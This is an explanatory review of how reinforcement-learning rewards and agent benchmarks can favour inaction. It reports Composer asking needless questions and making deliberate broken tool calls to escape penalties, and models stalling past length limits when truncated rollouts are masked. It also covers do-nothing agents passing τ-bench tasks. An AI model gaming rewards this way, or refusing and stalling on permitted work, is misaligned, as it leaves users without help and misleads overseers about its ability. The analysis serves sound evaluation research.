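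A later study trained a small model only to write the questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, first examined which missing details were most closely associated with failure. Error messages came first. They then rewarded the model, called CLARITI, for four properties of its questions:

- they did not ask for information already in the issue
- they were specific to the issue and different from one another
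- the full issue contained the answers
- they asked for the kinds of detail most closely associated with success

Each property made up a quarter of the reward. A set of questions had to pass each check before it could earn anything from the next, so the model could not score well by asking answerable questions whose answers it already had.

A separate coding agent received the answers and attempted 250 issues. It solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, and 41.6% with the full issue. CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the loss from missing information. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three issues, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

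Still, only about 37% of either model's questions were about missing information that the full issue contained. For one issue, all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, and CLARITI produced no questions.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. They conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and harm its work. That may be part of the cause, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. A version trained only on examples had a share of 38% but solved only 24.2% of the issues. The share of answerable questions is evidently a poor guide to whether the answers will help.

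This arrangement also prevents the behaviour seen in Composer. CLARITI never edits code, and the coding agent starts work after one round of questions whatever the answers are, so asking can't replace the attempt. But the coding agent can't ask about a problem it discovers halfway through.

Current models still depend heavily on good information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to question a simulated client before writing any code, then finish the job alone. It succeeded only if the software passed every test.

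| Coding model | No contact with client | After asking questions | Full requirements provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points. In the model above, with no extra penalty for failure, asking would be worthwhile if the total penalty for all the questions were below 0.43. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, completed 67% of the tasks after asking. The agents had instructions to clarify critical details, so these results show how much asking can help but not whether the models would have asked unprompted.

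An agent can get an answer and still misunderstand it. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8–6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. The benchmark doesn't limit questions and its main scores don't penalize them, so an agent can score well while asking far more questions than a real client would accept.

### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user answers immediately and never tires of questions or gives up on the agent. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. These choices make experiments repeatable and help isolate the value of information. But if designers train on such a user without penalizing questions, they have set c to zero.

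Real users also leave things out of their answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Not Every User Says It All* by hiding sentences from a simulated customer's replies while keeping the customer's knowledge and goals the same. When they hid each sentence with 40% probability, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with fully informative customers fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on travel and restaurant bookings.

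Asking more questions did little to help. In the booking tasks, adding a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a reply with hidden sentences. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. In a separate experiment, Bao and colleagues took 150 conversations at the point where an important detail seemed to have disappeared. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat the reply there recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% when counting only the cases that held up when the researchers checked them. Asking after every incomplete reply recovered only 12%.

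Training agents on less informative customers with standard reinforcement learning didn't improve how well they served those customers by more than the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the standard method gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so a question that obtained a missing date gets the same credit as a failed search repeated for no reason.

Their alternative has the agent record what the task needs and what is still missing, then compares turns from different rollouts where these records match. For a 2-billion-parameter agent on the booking tasks, this raised success with the less informative customers from 72.0% to 76.8%. The agent asked more questions than agents trained with the other methods examined but needed fewer customer replies overall, 5.9 per conversation compared with at least 7.3.

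Even these customers were easier to deal with than many people, because a visible marker replaced each hidden sentence and showed the agent that something was missing. A person who forgets to mention a requirement leaves no marker. Training on real users avoids errors in the simulation, which is one of Cursor's reasons for doing it, but Composer's questions show that this isn't enough if the reward doesn't account for the burden of answering them.

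### How often deployed agents ask

In public statements, developers generally favour asking when a request is unclear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. Cursor wants Composer to clarify ambiguous prompts. It tests Composer 2 on such prompts, and on whether the model leaves code alone when a user only wants an answer. Neither company gives a threshold for when the agent should ask rather than proceed.

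Anthropic also measured how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions, using 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic JS, a software company that summarized the results, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The experienced users also more often let the agent work without approving each step, so they may have been stepping in only when something went wrong.

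Claude sorted the reasons for a sample of these stops. It had stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%), getting missing passwords or access (12%) and asking for approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and some of those interruptions may have happened when the agent should have asked. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

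Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent that had learned to ask questions to avoid likely failures would show the same increase. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether users' answers changed what the agent did next and whether those changes improved the work.

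## Failed attempts that drop out of the training data

Besides asking questions, Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to read files or run terminal commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these failures didn't count against the model. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

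Composer reportedly made broken calls deliberately, but training could produce the habit without any intention. If some attempts at a hard task happen to contain a broken call, they escape the penalty that other failed attempts receive, so each update leaves broken calls relatively more common on hard tasks.

Cursor gives no figures for how often this happened, but the explanation is easier to check than the one for the clarifying questions because Cursor has described both the faulty rule and the correction. The correction was also simpler, since broken tool calls, unlike clarifying questions, have no legitimate use and Cursor could penalize all of them.

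### Why dropping out can beat failing

Any rule that removes failed attempts from training can have this effect. One common rule masks truncated rollouts, which are attempts cut off at a limit on time, steps or tokens.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at one problem. Two succeed and earn 1, three finish but fail and earn 0, and three run out of time. The designers can count the timeouts as failures worth 0. They can also remove them before calculating the group's average reward, or keep them in the average as zeros and remove them only from the update. (The numbers are invented, and the division by the standard deviation is left out.)

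| Treatment of timeouts | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a finished failure | Advantage of a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop before averaging | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | No update |
| Drop after averaging | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | No update |

When timeouts count as failures, training discourages them as strongly as it discourages attempts that finish and fail. If the designers drop timeouts before averaging, training no longer discourages them and discourages finished failures more strongly than before, so an agent can avoid the penalty for failing by running out of time.

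A rollout with no update has the same effect as one with an advantage of zero, so dropping out is worth as much as an average attempt. If b is the average reward and p is the chance that an attempt will succeed if the agent finishes it, finishing has an expected advantage of

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(0 − b) = p − b

The indifference point is therefore b. If timeouts are dropped before averaging, the agent does better by running out of time whenever its chance of success is below 40%.

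The threshold can then rise even though the agent solves the problem no more often. If the agent learns to turn two of its three finished failures into timeouts, two of the three remaining attempts are successes, and the average rises to 0.67. An attempt with a 50% chance of success was worth finishing before, but no longer is. If the designers instead compute the average before dropping timeouts, it stays at 0.25 however many failures become timeouts.

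Dropping timeouts after averaging also preserves some incentive to finish. The advantages of the five finished attempts add up to 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so on balance the update makes finishing more likely. With timeouts dropped before averaging, the sum is 2 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = 0, and the update favours success over failure without favouring finishing in general. If one attempt succeeds and seven time out, dropping the timeouts before averaging leaves only the successful attempt, so its advantage is zero and it contributes nothing to the update. Had the timeouts counted as failures, its advantage would have been +0.875.

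### Why developers mask at all

A mathematics response that hits its length limit has no final answer, so it earns no reward even if every step was right. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that penalizing such responses can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was valid. Their remedy, overlong filtering, excludes every truncated response from the training loss.

Yu and colleagues tested the filtering by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. It made training steadier and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, from 30% to 36%. They added their techniques one after another, so the size of this gain may depend on the order.

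They also added a length penalty that started at 16,384 tokens and rose linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with this addition. Unlike masking, the penalty gives the model an incentive to finish before the limit.

*DeepSWE Preview* extends the idea to a coding agent. Its training masked any rollout that filled the model's context, reached the maximum number of steps or took more than 20 minutes to generate. According to Together AI's account of the reward, a patch earned 0 if it failed any of the selected tests or if they ran for longer than five minutes. Submitting a slow patch therefore counted as a failure, while a rollout that reached a limit without submitting anything was masked. In theory, this makes it safer to keep working than to submit a patch that will probably fail.

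The case for masking is stronger when the agent did not cause the failure. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in containers, which are isolated copies of a software environment. They spread about 13,000 container images over several machines, and some containers failed to start because of hardware or storage faults. They masked those attempts because penalizing them would have added noise. The agent could not have caused these faults, since its container never started. If an agent could crash its own container, the same rule would let it avoid the penalty for a failing attempt. Published test scores can involve a similar distinction. Epoch AI reports results from a separate benchmark, also called DeepSWE, that counts timeouts as failures and excludes infrastructure errors.

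### Policies that finish less often

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared all three treatments of truncated responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a response limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, roughly 40% of its responses exceeded that limit.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model's overall accuracy is the share of responses it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those responses (5/8 × 2/5 = 2/8 in the example above). The model can therefore raise its score by finishing more often or by answering better. When truncated responses counted as failures, it at first only finished more often. During the first 100 steps, the truncated share fell sharply, but accuracy on finished responses also fell sharply before starting to recover slightly. He and colleagues tried masking because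 they wanted training to improve the answers themselves.

Dropping truncated responses before averaging improved accuracy on finished responses, but the truncated share rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this an apparent form of reward hacking. Dropping truncated responses after averaging gave results between the other two treatments, as expected from the arithmetic.

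The longer responses may still have contained useful work. When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which responses rarely reached, all three treatments produced the same accuracy, so masking had no benefit even with the extra room. The model trained with truncated responses dropped before averaging could still solve the problems, but its training gave it no incentive to solve them within the shorter limit. Training that counted truncated responses as failures cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while keeping accuracy about the same. He and colleagues used no masking for their final models.

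Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, saw the same pattern with a different algorithm and worked out why it occurs. Their algorithm takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. If designers drop truncated rollouts from the training of both networks, the critic learns the average reward of finished attempts only. Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy's update then maximizes

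E[reward | the attempt finishes]

which is the average reward among finished attempts, however few of them there are. An agent that finishes 100 attempts and solves 20 scores 20% on this measure. If it finishes only 10 and solves 8, it scores 80%, despite solving 12 fewer problems. The proof treats a whole response as one action and assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. It need not hold exactly when the algorithm calculates an advantage for each token.

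Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded truncated attempts from both networks' training, the reward on finished attempts improved, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. On mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, truncation also increased and scores fell.

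These two sets of experiments are the best measured evidence that a policy can exploit masking. A general drift towards longer responses could also increase truncation, but He and colleagues changed only how truncated responses were treated, and the share of truncated responses fell when they counted. Neither group tested whether the models ran over the limit mainly when they were about to fail, as Jackson and colleagues describe in Composer. Researchers could test this by letting truncated attempts continue and comparing their success rate with that of finished attempts.

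### Longer responses and unstable training

Other experiments show weaker signs of the same incentive. *VL Norm*, a 2025 paper on how to weight responses of different lengths, includes a test of overlong filtering on a 3-billion-parameter model that solved number puzzles. Filtering produced the longest responses of any method compared, which the paper attributes to the lack of a penalty on masked responses. Neither filtering nor the gradual penalty from *DAPO* improved performance. The *DAPO* penalty produced the shortest responses and seemed to limit exploration.

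Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the share of truncated responses that they masked while training models to write code. The more they masked, the faster responses grew and the closer to the length limit they levelled off. The newer Qwen models in the study tended to write longer responses during training anyway, but this can't explain why the growth depended on the masking rate. With complete masking, the models' scores rose quickly and then dropped. This is consistent with the models exploiting the lack of a penalty for truncated responses, but the responses also became less varied, which could have lowered the scores by itself.

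When Song and colleagues copied DeepSWE's masking, the reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed, but they found no clear sign of exploitation. They suggest that the results differed because of the starting point and the data. DeepSWE's training began without learning from demonstrations and used simpler problems, while their own model had already learned from many long demonstrations.

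Song and colleagues' agent also stalled in a way that masking did not cause. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ended with the agent writing, changing and rerunning tests until it reached a limit, without ever submitting its work. In 24.3% of these rollouts, the unfinished code had already fixed the problem. Song and colleagues attribute the stalling to a lack of confidence and to tests too strict for the agent to satisfy. If the agent had been stalling to hide failures, fewer of these rollouts would probably have contained working fixes.

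Masking could still have made this habit harder to correct. But Song and colleagues report that the reward that replaced masking led to longer rollouts, so their experiment provides no direct evidence that masking lengthened the attempts.

### When masking helps

The length limit may explain some of the disagreement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage they compared masking truncated responses with penalizing them. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens and helped less at 16,000. The two methods were nearly equal at 24,000, and penalizing was better at 32,000.

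At the start of the stage with the shortest limit, about 30% of responses ran over, so a penalty would have punished many sound attempts. Longer limits cut off fewer of them. Once the limit reached 32,000 tokens, the penalty mostly taught the model to be concise. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics test, penalizing finally reached 71.4% and masking 70.2%, a modest difference when repeated measurements of one model vary by about 0.7 points. The difference was larger on recent programming problems, where penalizing reached 48.0% and masking 45.1%.

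The model trained with penalties kept its lead when Liu and colleagues doubled the limit for the test. They contrast this with DeepCoder, whose developers found that masking helped the coding model make use of longer limits.

Liu and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues, who saw no benefit from masking at the shortest limit. Both teams used models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the base model is an unlikely cause. The difference may come from the demonstrations, the training problems or the details of the masking.

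Zhou and colleagues found that masking can help if truncated rollouts remain in the critic's training. The critic then predicts the average reward over all attempts, and the policy's update gains an extra term:

(average reward of finished attempts − average reward of all attempts) × push towards finishing

In the eight-rollout example, the difference is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Over five finished attempts this adds up to 0.75, which is the same incentive to finish as when timeouts are dropped after averaging. Zhou and colleagues also show that the distortion from masking the policy's update shrinks as truncation becomes rarer.

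On coding problems, this version earned the highest reward of the three and had less truncation. Training both networks on every rollout, with no masking, led to repeated collapses. The policy-only version was also unstable. Two of its three coding runs collapsed, as did a mathematics run. Its best scores were higher than those of training without masking on coding and web-search questions, but lower on mathematics (60.7% compared with 64.1%).

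The final method keeps the policy-only masking and changes how the critic learns, mainly by giving less weight to problems on which rewards vary widely. It scored best on all three kinds of task and never collapsed in the reported runs. The critic may therefore have caused much of the instability that seemed to come from the treatment of truncated rollouts.

| Experiment | Token limit | Treatment of truncated rollouts | Result | Evidence of |
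|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | About 16,000–20,000 | Masked | AIME accuracy up from 30% to 36% | Benefit |
| He and colleagues, reasoning | About 8,000 | Dropped before averaging | More truncation, lower overall accuracy | Exploitation |
| Zhou and colleagues, coding | 32,768 | Dropped for policy and critic | Truncation near 100% | Exploitation |
| Zhou and colleagues, coding | 32,768 | Dropped for policy only | Highest reward of three versions, but two of three runs collapsed | Benefit and instability |
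| *VL Norm*, number puzzles | Not given | Masked | Longest responses, no gain | Longer outputs |
| Li and colleagues, coding | About 8,000 | All masked | Faster growth in length, early peak, then decline | Longer outputs and instability |
| Song and colleagues, coding agent | About 108,000 | Masked | Falling reward, then collapse | Instability |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | About 8,000–32,000 | Masked | Better at short limits, worse at the longest | Benefit that depends on the limit |

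The two clear cases of exploitation come from designs that removed truncated rollouts from both the baseline and the update. The comparison covers too few designs to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A developer who reads only that a pipeline "masks truncated rollouts" can't tell which incentive it creates.

### Keeping unfinished attempts in training

One compromise is to mask only some of the truncated responses. Li and colleagues mask a truncated response with a set probability, and only if it is not known to be wrong and does not end in repetition. They check for repetition by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. A model therefore can't avoid a penalty by repeating text until it reaches the length limit, and other ways of reaching the limit don't reliably avoid one.

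Suppose the masking probability is 30% and the three timeouts in the eight-rollout example pass the other checks. They stay in the average, so each has an expected advantage of 0.7 × (−0.25) = −0.175. Training therefore discourages running out of time, though slightly less than failing. In the experiments, partial masking was more stable than complete masking or none, and performed better at the end. With smaller masking rates, performance peaked later and higher. Li and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17.6% for their full method, but that method includes other changes, such as a different sampling temperature, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of partial masking alone.

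Song and colleagues instead stopped the agent from leaving attempts unscored. When a rollout reached a limit on time, steps or tokens, the system submitted whatever code the agent had written and ran the tests. A working fix earned 1 if the agent submitted it and 0.5 if the system did. Code that failed the tests earned 0 in both cases.

If one of the three timeouts in the example contained a working fix, the eight rewards would average 0.31. That timeout would have an advantage of +0.19, compared with +0.69 for a voluntary success and −0.31 for a failure of either kind. The agent gets some credit for good work that it didn't submit, but submitting it would have earned more, so it has a reason to submit next time. It also can't hide a failure by continuing until the timeout.

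The agent was also told after every turn how many steps remained, so it could plan for the limit. Under this scheme, the reward grew steadily, and reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 57.8% to 61.4%. In testing, many of its attempts still lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 turns allowed, while the version without reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. Halving the reward at the limit gives an agent no reason to save turns before that point.

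None of these methods helps when every attempt at a problem fails, because a group of attempts with equal rewards produces no update. Yu and colleagues discard such groups and sample others in their place, so the hardest problems can drop out of training.

*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep failed attempts in the training data. When every attempt at a task fails, the system restarts the agent partway through a known successful rollout. It moves the starting point closer to the end if the task is still too hard, and further back as the agent improves. Once some attempts succeed, the failed ones have a negative advantage again. The complete training recipe raised the model's success rate on a set of difficult agent tasks from 9.2% to 37.1%, but it also included new environments and demonstrations, so the contribution of the restarts is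 unknown.

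## Tests that count inaction as success

Like training, tests can reward inaction. If a benchmark checks only the final state of a task, and that state should match the starting one, an agent that does nothing passes. The best-known example is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024 to test customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and must follow a written policy. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

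When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the company's database with the one that correct handling would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain text, such as a number. The grader therefore doesn't have to judge the quality of the conversation, and an agent can't pass by merely claiming to have changed a booking.

### A refund the agent should refuse

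Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable flight and get a refund. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that the policy forbids a refund and declines. This leaves the database unchanged, which matches the target. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too if the task requires no particular text.

| What the agent does | Database afterwards | Result |
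|---|---|---|
| Checks the booking and declines | Unchanged | Pass |
| Declines without checking | Unchanged | Pass |
| Returns an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass |
| Issues the refund | Changed | Fail |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) added that doing nothing also beat one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. Another agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passed some tasks that are checked by looking for particular text.

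These scores show a flaw in the test, not a learned strategy, because the researchers wrote the do-nothing agent by hand rather than training it. A low-scoring model might have attempted every task and made mistakes.

Repeating the test doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's score either. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task k times in a row. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k, because it does the same thing every time.

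Broader measures of reliability have the same weakness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages three scores: how consistently an agent behaves, how well its accuracy holds up when requests or tools change slightly, and how well its stated confidence predicts its results. By the paper's formulas, an agent that sent every airline customer the same refusal, passed the same 38% of tasks and always reported 38% confidence would score 1 for consistency, 1 for robustness and about 0.76 for its confidence, an average of 0.92.

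The highest reliability score on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard is only 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues intend reliability to complement accuracy, and they report it separately from success. A high reliability score means little without evidence that the agent can do the work.

### The checklist and later corrections

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark developers. One item is to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this item. GAIA's trivial agent was a search engine, so by this assessment none of the ten had published a score for an agent that does nothing.

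The do-nothing score is easy to obtain and can reveal different problems. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the tasks because some questions have "N/A" as the correct answer and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. For BIRD, a test of writing database queries, Zhu and colleagues report a do-nothing score of 0%, as a developer would hope.

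The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* includes a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38% on τ-bench. The benchmark's airline tasks also had other faults. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench in *SABER* and published a corrected version. Rabanser and colleagues credit them with finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and use only the other 26 in their results.

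Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the faults in the excluded tasks. Some had answer keys that were incorrect, such as those with wrong passenger details, or that broke the airline's policy. Others had ambiguous descriptions, or dates in the past that made the requested action impossible. On the original 50 tasks, four of the 13 listed agents scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, and the best scored 58.8%. On the 26 clean tasks, scores ranged from 32.1% to 83.1%.

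Removing faulty tasks doesn't necessarily lower the score for doing nothing. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks. Any number of those 19 could be among the 26 clean tasks, so its score on the clean tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 73%.

Correcting a task can help an idle agent. In one airline task that Cuadron and colleagues examined, the answer key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows a certificate only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted neither. In the corrected solution, the agent only looks up the customer's details, which doesn't change the database. An idle agent would have failed the original task, but it would leave the database in the state that the corrected task requires.

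τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark that Sierra released in March 2026, appears to keep this weakness in at least one task. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits outside audits with many of the corrections to older tasks. In a sample task in EvalScope's *τ³-bench*, a customer asks to cancel a flight and, if the agent refuses, objects that she had been told she didn't need insurance. The task file states that the agent should refuse. But the score depends only on the database and on information the agent must give the customer, and the file lists no required actions or information, so an agent that did nothing would probably still pass.

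### If such a grader supplied the training reward

Suppose developers trained an agent on the original airline tasks, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Doing nothing would earn 0.38 on average, so an agent that tried every task and passed 35% of them would earn more by giving up on all of them. On the retail tasks, where doing nothing earns only 0.06, even a weak agent would do better by trying.

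An agent could do better still by idling only on the kinds of request that policy often forbids. Let q be the share of refund requests that the agent should refuse. Suppose it handles a permitted refund correctly with probability s and declines a forbidden one with probability d. Handling every request returns

(1 − q)s + qd

while doing nothing returns q. Handling requests is therefore better only when

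(1 − q)s > q(1 − d)

If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each permitted refund it completes and each forbidden one it doesn't grant, handling requests earns more than doing nothing only when the reward from completing permitted refunds exceeds what the agent loses by granting forbidden ones. If 60% of requests are forbidden, and the agent completes 40% of permitted refunds and declines 70% of forbidden ones, it averages 0.58 per request, while doing nothing averages 0.60. It would average 0.62 if it learned to complete half of the permitted refunds, but it might never learn to do so if training had already taught it to ignore refund requests.

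The training update wouldn't distinguish a careful refusal from an empty reply. Suppose that in four rollouts of a task where a refund is forbidden, one agent checks the booking and declines, one does nothing, and two issue the refund. The mean reward is 0.5, so the careful refusal and the empty reply both have an advantage of +0.5. If the reward also included a small penalty for each token or tool call, as Composer 2's does, the empty reply would have the larger advantage.

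Permitted refunds would push the other way, but only if the agent sometimes completes them.

The audits of τ-bench don't show whether this has happened, because they tested finished models or hand-written agents. Composer's falling edit rate shows that a deployed model can respond to a similar incentive, but its reward came from live use rather than a comparison of databases. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the original grader and one with a grader that also requires the agent to look up the booking and explain its refusal. If only the first copy replied less and less often, the grader would be the likely cause.

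### When time runs out

Benchmarks need a rule for attempts that reach a time or step limit. They can count these attempts as failures, exclude them from the score, or grade the state the agent reached.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, finishes 70 and gets 42 right. Nine of the 30 unfinished tasks happen to be in the correct state when time runs out. The agent then starts to stall on 20 tasks that it used to finish and get wrong, leaving everything unchanged. In five of those tasks, no change is the correct outcome. (The numbers are invented.)

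| Treatment of timeouts | Score before stalling | Score after stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 42% | 42% |
| Exclude | 60% | 84% |
| Grade the state reached | 51% | 56% |

Excluding timeouts rewards stalling most, as it does in training. Counting them as failures removes this reward but gives no credit for correct work that was unfinished. Grading the state the agent reached gives that credit, but it also lets an agent pass by waiting whenever the correct outcome is to change nothing. The original τ-bench experiments limited agents to 30 actions. If timeouts were graded by the state reached, an agent that spent all 30 on harmless lookups could pass the task in which the refund is forbidden.

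The choice of rule can noticeably change a score. Early in training, Song and colleagues' agent produced some working fixes that it never submitted. Counting these as failures would have lowered its measured success rate by about five percentage points.

Some timeouts have causes outside the agent. Zhu and colleagues point out that SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, uses fixed time limits in its tests, so a slow machine could change the result. WebArena's websites can also block an agent that sends too many requests. Their checklist recommends detecting such interruptions and stopping the evaluation. Stopping is safer than excluding the interrupted attempts if the agent could cause the interruption, for example by sending the same request repeatedly.

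A longer limit can show how much of a low score comes from running out of time. If a benchmark counts 30 timeouts in 100 attempts as failures, more time can add at most 30 percentage points, as long as the attempts that already finished don't change. If the agent then solves 24 of the 30, the original limit understated its ability, but if it solves only two, the extra time mostly prolonged failures. In He and colleagues' experiments, the original limit understated ability, since their models were equally accurate with a longer limit.

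### Agents that repeat themselves, stop early or keep going

Agents are often slow or repetitive for reasons other than a learned preference for stalling. In the tests that Sierra released with τ³-bench, some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. Voice agents sometimes asked a customer repeatedly to confirm a cancellation because background noise had drowned out the "yes". Others completed one part of a request and lost track of the rest. An outcome score would record both as failures, although the first calls for better speech recognition and the second for better tracking of the request.

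Harder tasks can also make agents work longer. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Google's Gemini models and many of Anthropic's Claude models took more actions on the harder tasks, which the researchers call a "try harder" strategy. Counting steps alone would make this look much like stalling. The difference is whether the extra actions uncover new information or bring the task closer to completion.

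Some tests measure the opposite problem, where an agent acts when it shouldn't. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab gave coding agents software issues that someone had already fixed, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar codebases. The correct response was to leave the code alone, though agents could edit tests and documentation.

None of the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored significantly above 50%. Claude models and GLM-5 reached about 50%, and most of the others scored below 30%. Many agents therefore changed code that had nothing wrong with it. A request to fix a bug implies that the bug exists, which may partly explain why they kept looking for something to change. At least in this setting, the agents were much more prone to needless action than to inaction.

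An idle agent would score 100% on this test, where the issues have already been fixed, and 0% on the same issues before the fixes. Developers need both versions to find out whether an agent can tell when a change is needed. Over-refusal tests pair safe and unsafe prompts for the same reason.

Each impossible task in a test needs a nearly identical task that is possible. For example, a customer-service test could include two similar refund requests, one for a refundable ticket and one for a non-refundable ticket. An agent that always declines would pass one and fail the other. To pass both for the right reason, an agent would have to look up the ticket. If the test contained only forbidden refunds, training on it could teach an agent to refuse all refunds.

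### Measurements that expose inaction

The do-nothing score is the simplest place to start, and it is most useful when developers also report results separately for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't. The original airline set has 19 tasks that an idle agent passes and 31 that it fails. Two agents could both pass 25 of the 50 in very different ways:

| | Idle agent passes (19 tasks) | Idle agent fails (31 tasks) | Overall |
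|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 | 6 | 50% |
| Agent B | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Do-nothing agent | 19 | 0 | 38% |

Agent A completes only 19% of the tasks that require more than inaction, compared with 48% for agent B. But agent B makes forbidden changes or other mistakes on nearly half of the tasks that require only inaction. Neither problem is visible in the overall score. If agent A had behaved like agent B earlier in training, that would suggest it had learned to act less.

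Developers can detect such a shift by tracking how often the agent acts over the course of training. They need to count actions that change something separately from those that only gather information. In the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues studied, only about 14–18% of steps changed the database, so an agent could stop making changes altogether and still take more than 80% as many steps as before.

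Cuadron and colleagues also compared the number of changes in each attempt with the number in a successful one. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch multiplied the odds of success by 0.04. That would lower a 50% chance of success to about 4%, whereas an additional mismatch in the number of lookups would lower it only to about 45%. Part of this difference comes from the grading method, because a missing or extra change usually leaves the database in the wrong state.

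The measure treats a missing change and an extra one alike, so developers would have to record which of the two occurred to detect inaction. Suppose successful attempts average 1.5 changes per task, and an agent's average falls from 1.4 to 0.6 during training while its lookups stay constant. The agent is increasingly leaving work undone, even if its score rises because it makes fewer forbidden changes. An agent that had learned to make fewer mistakes would stay closer to 1.5.

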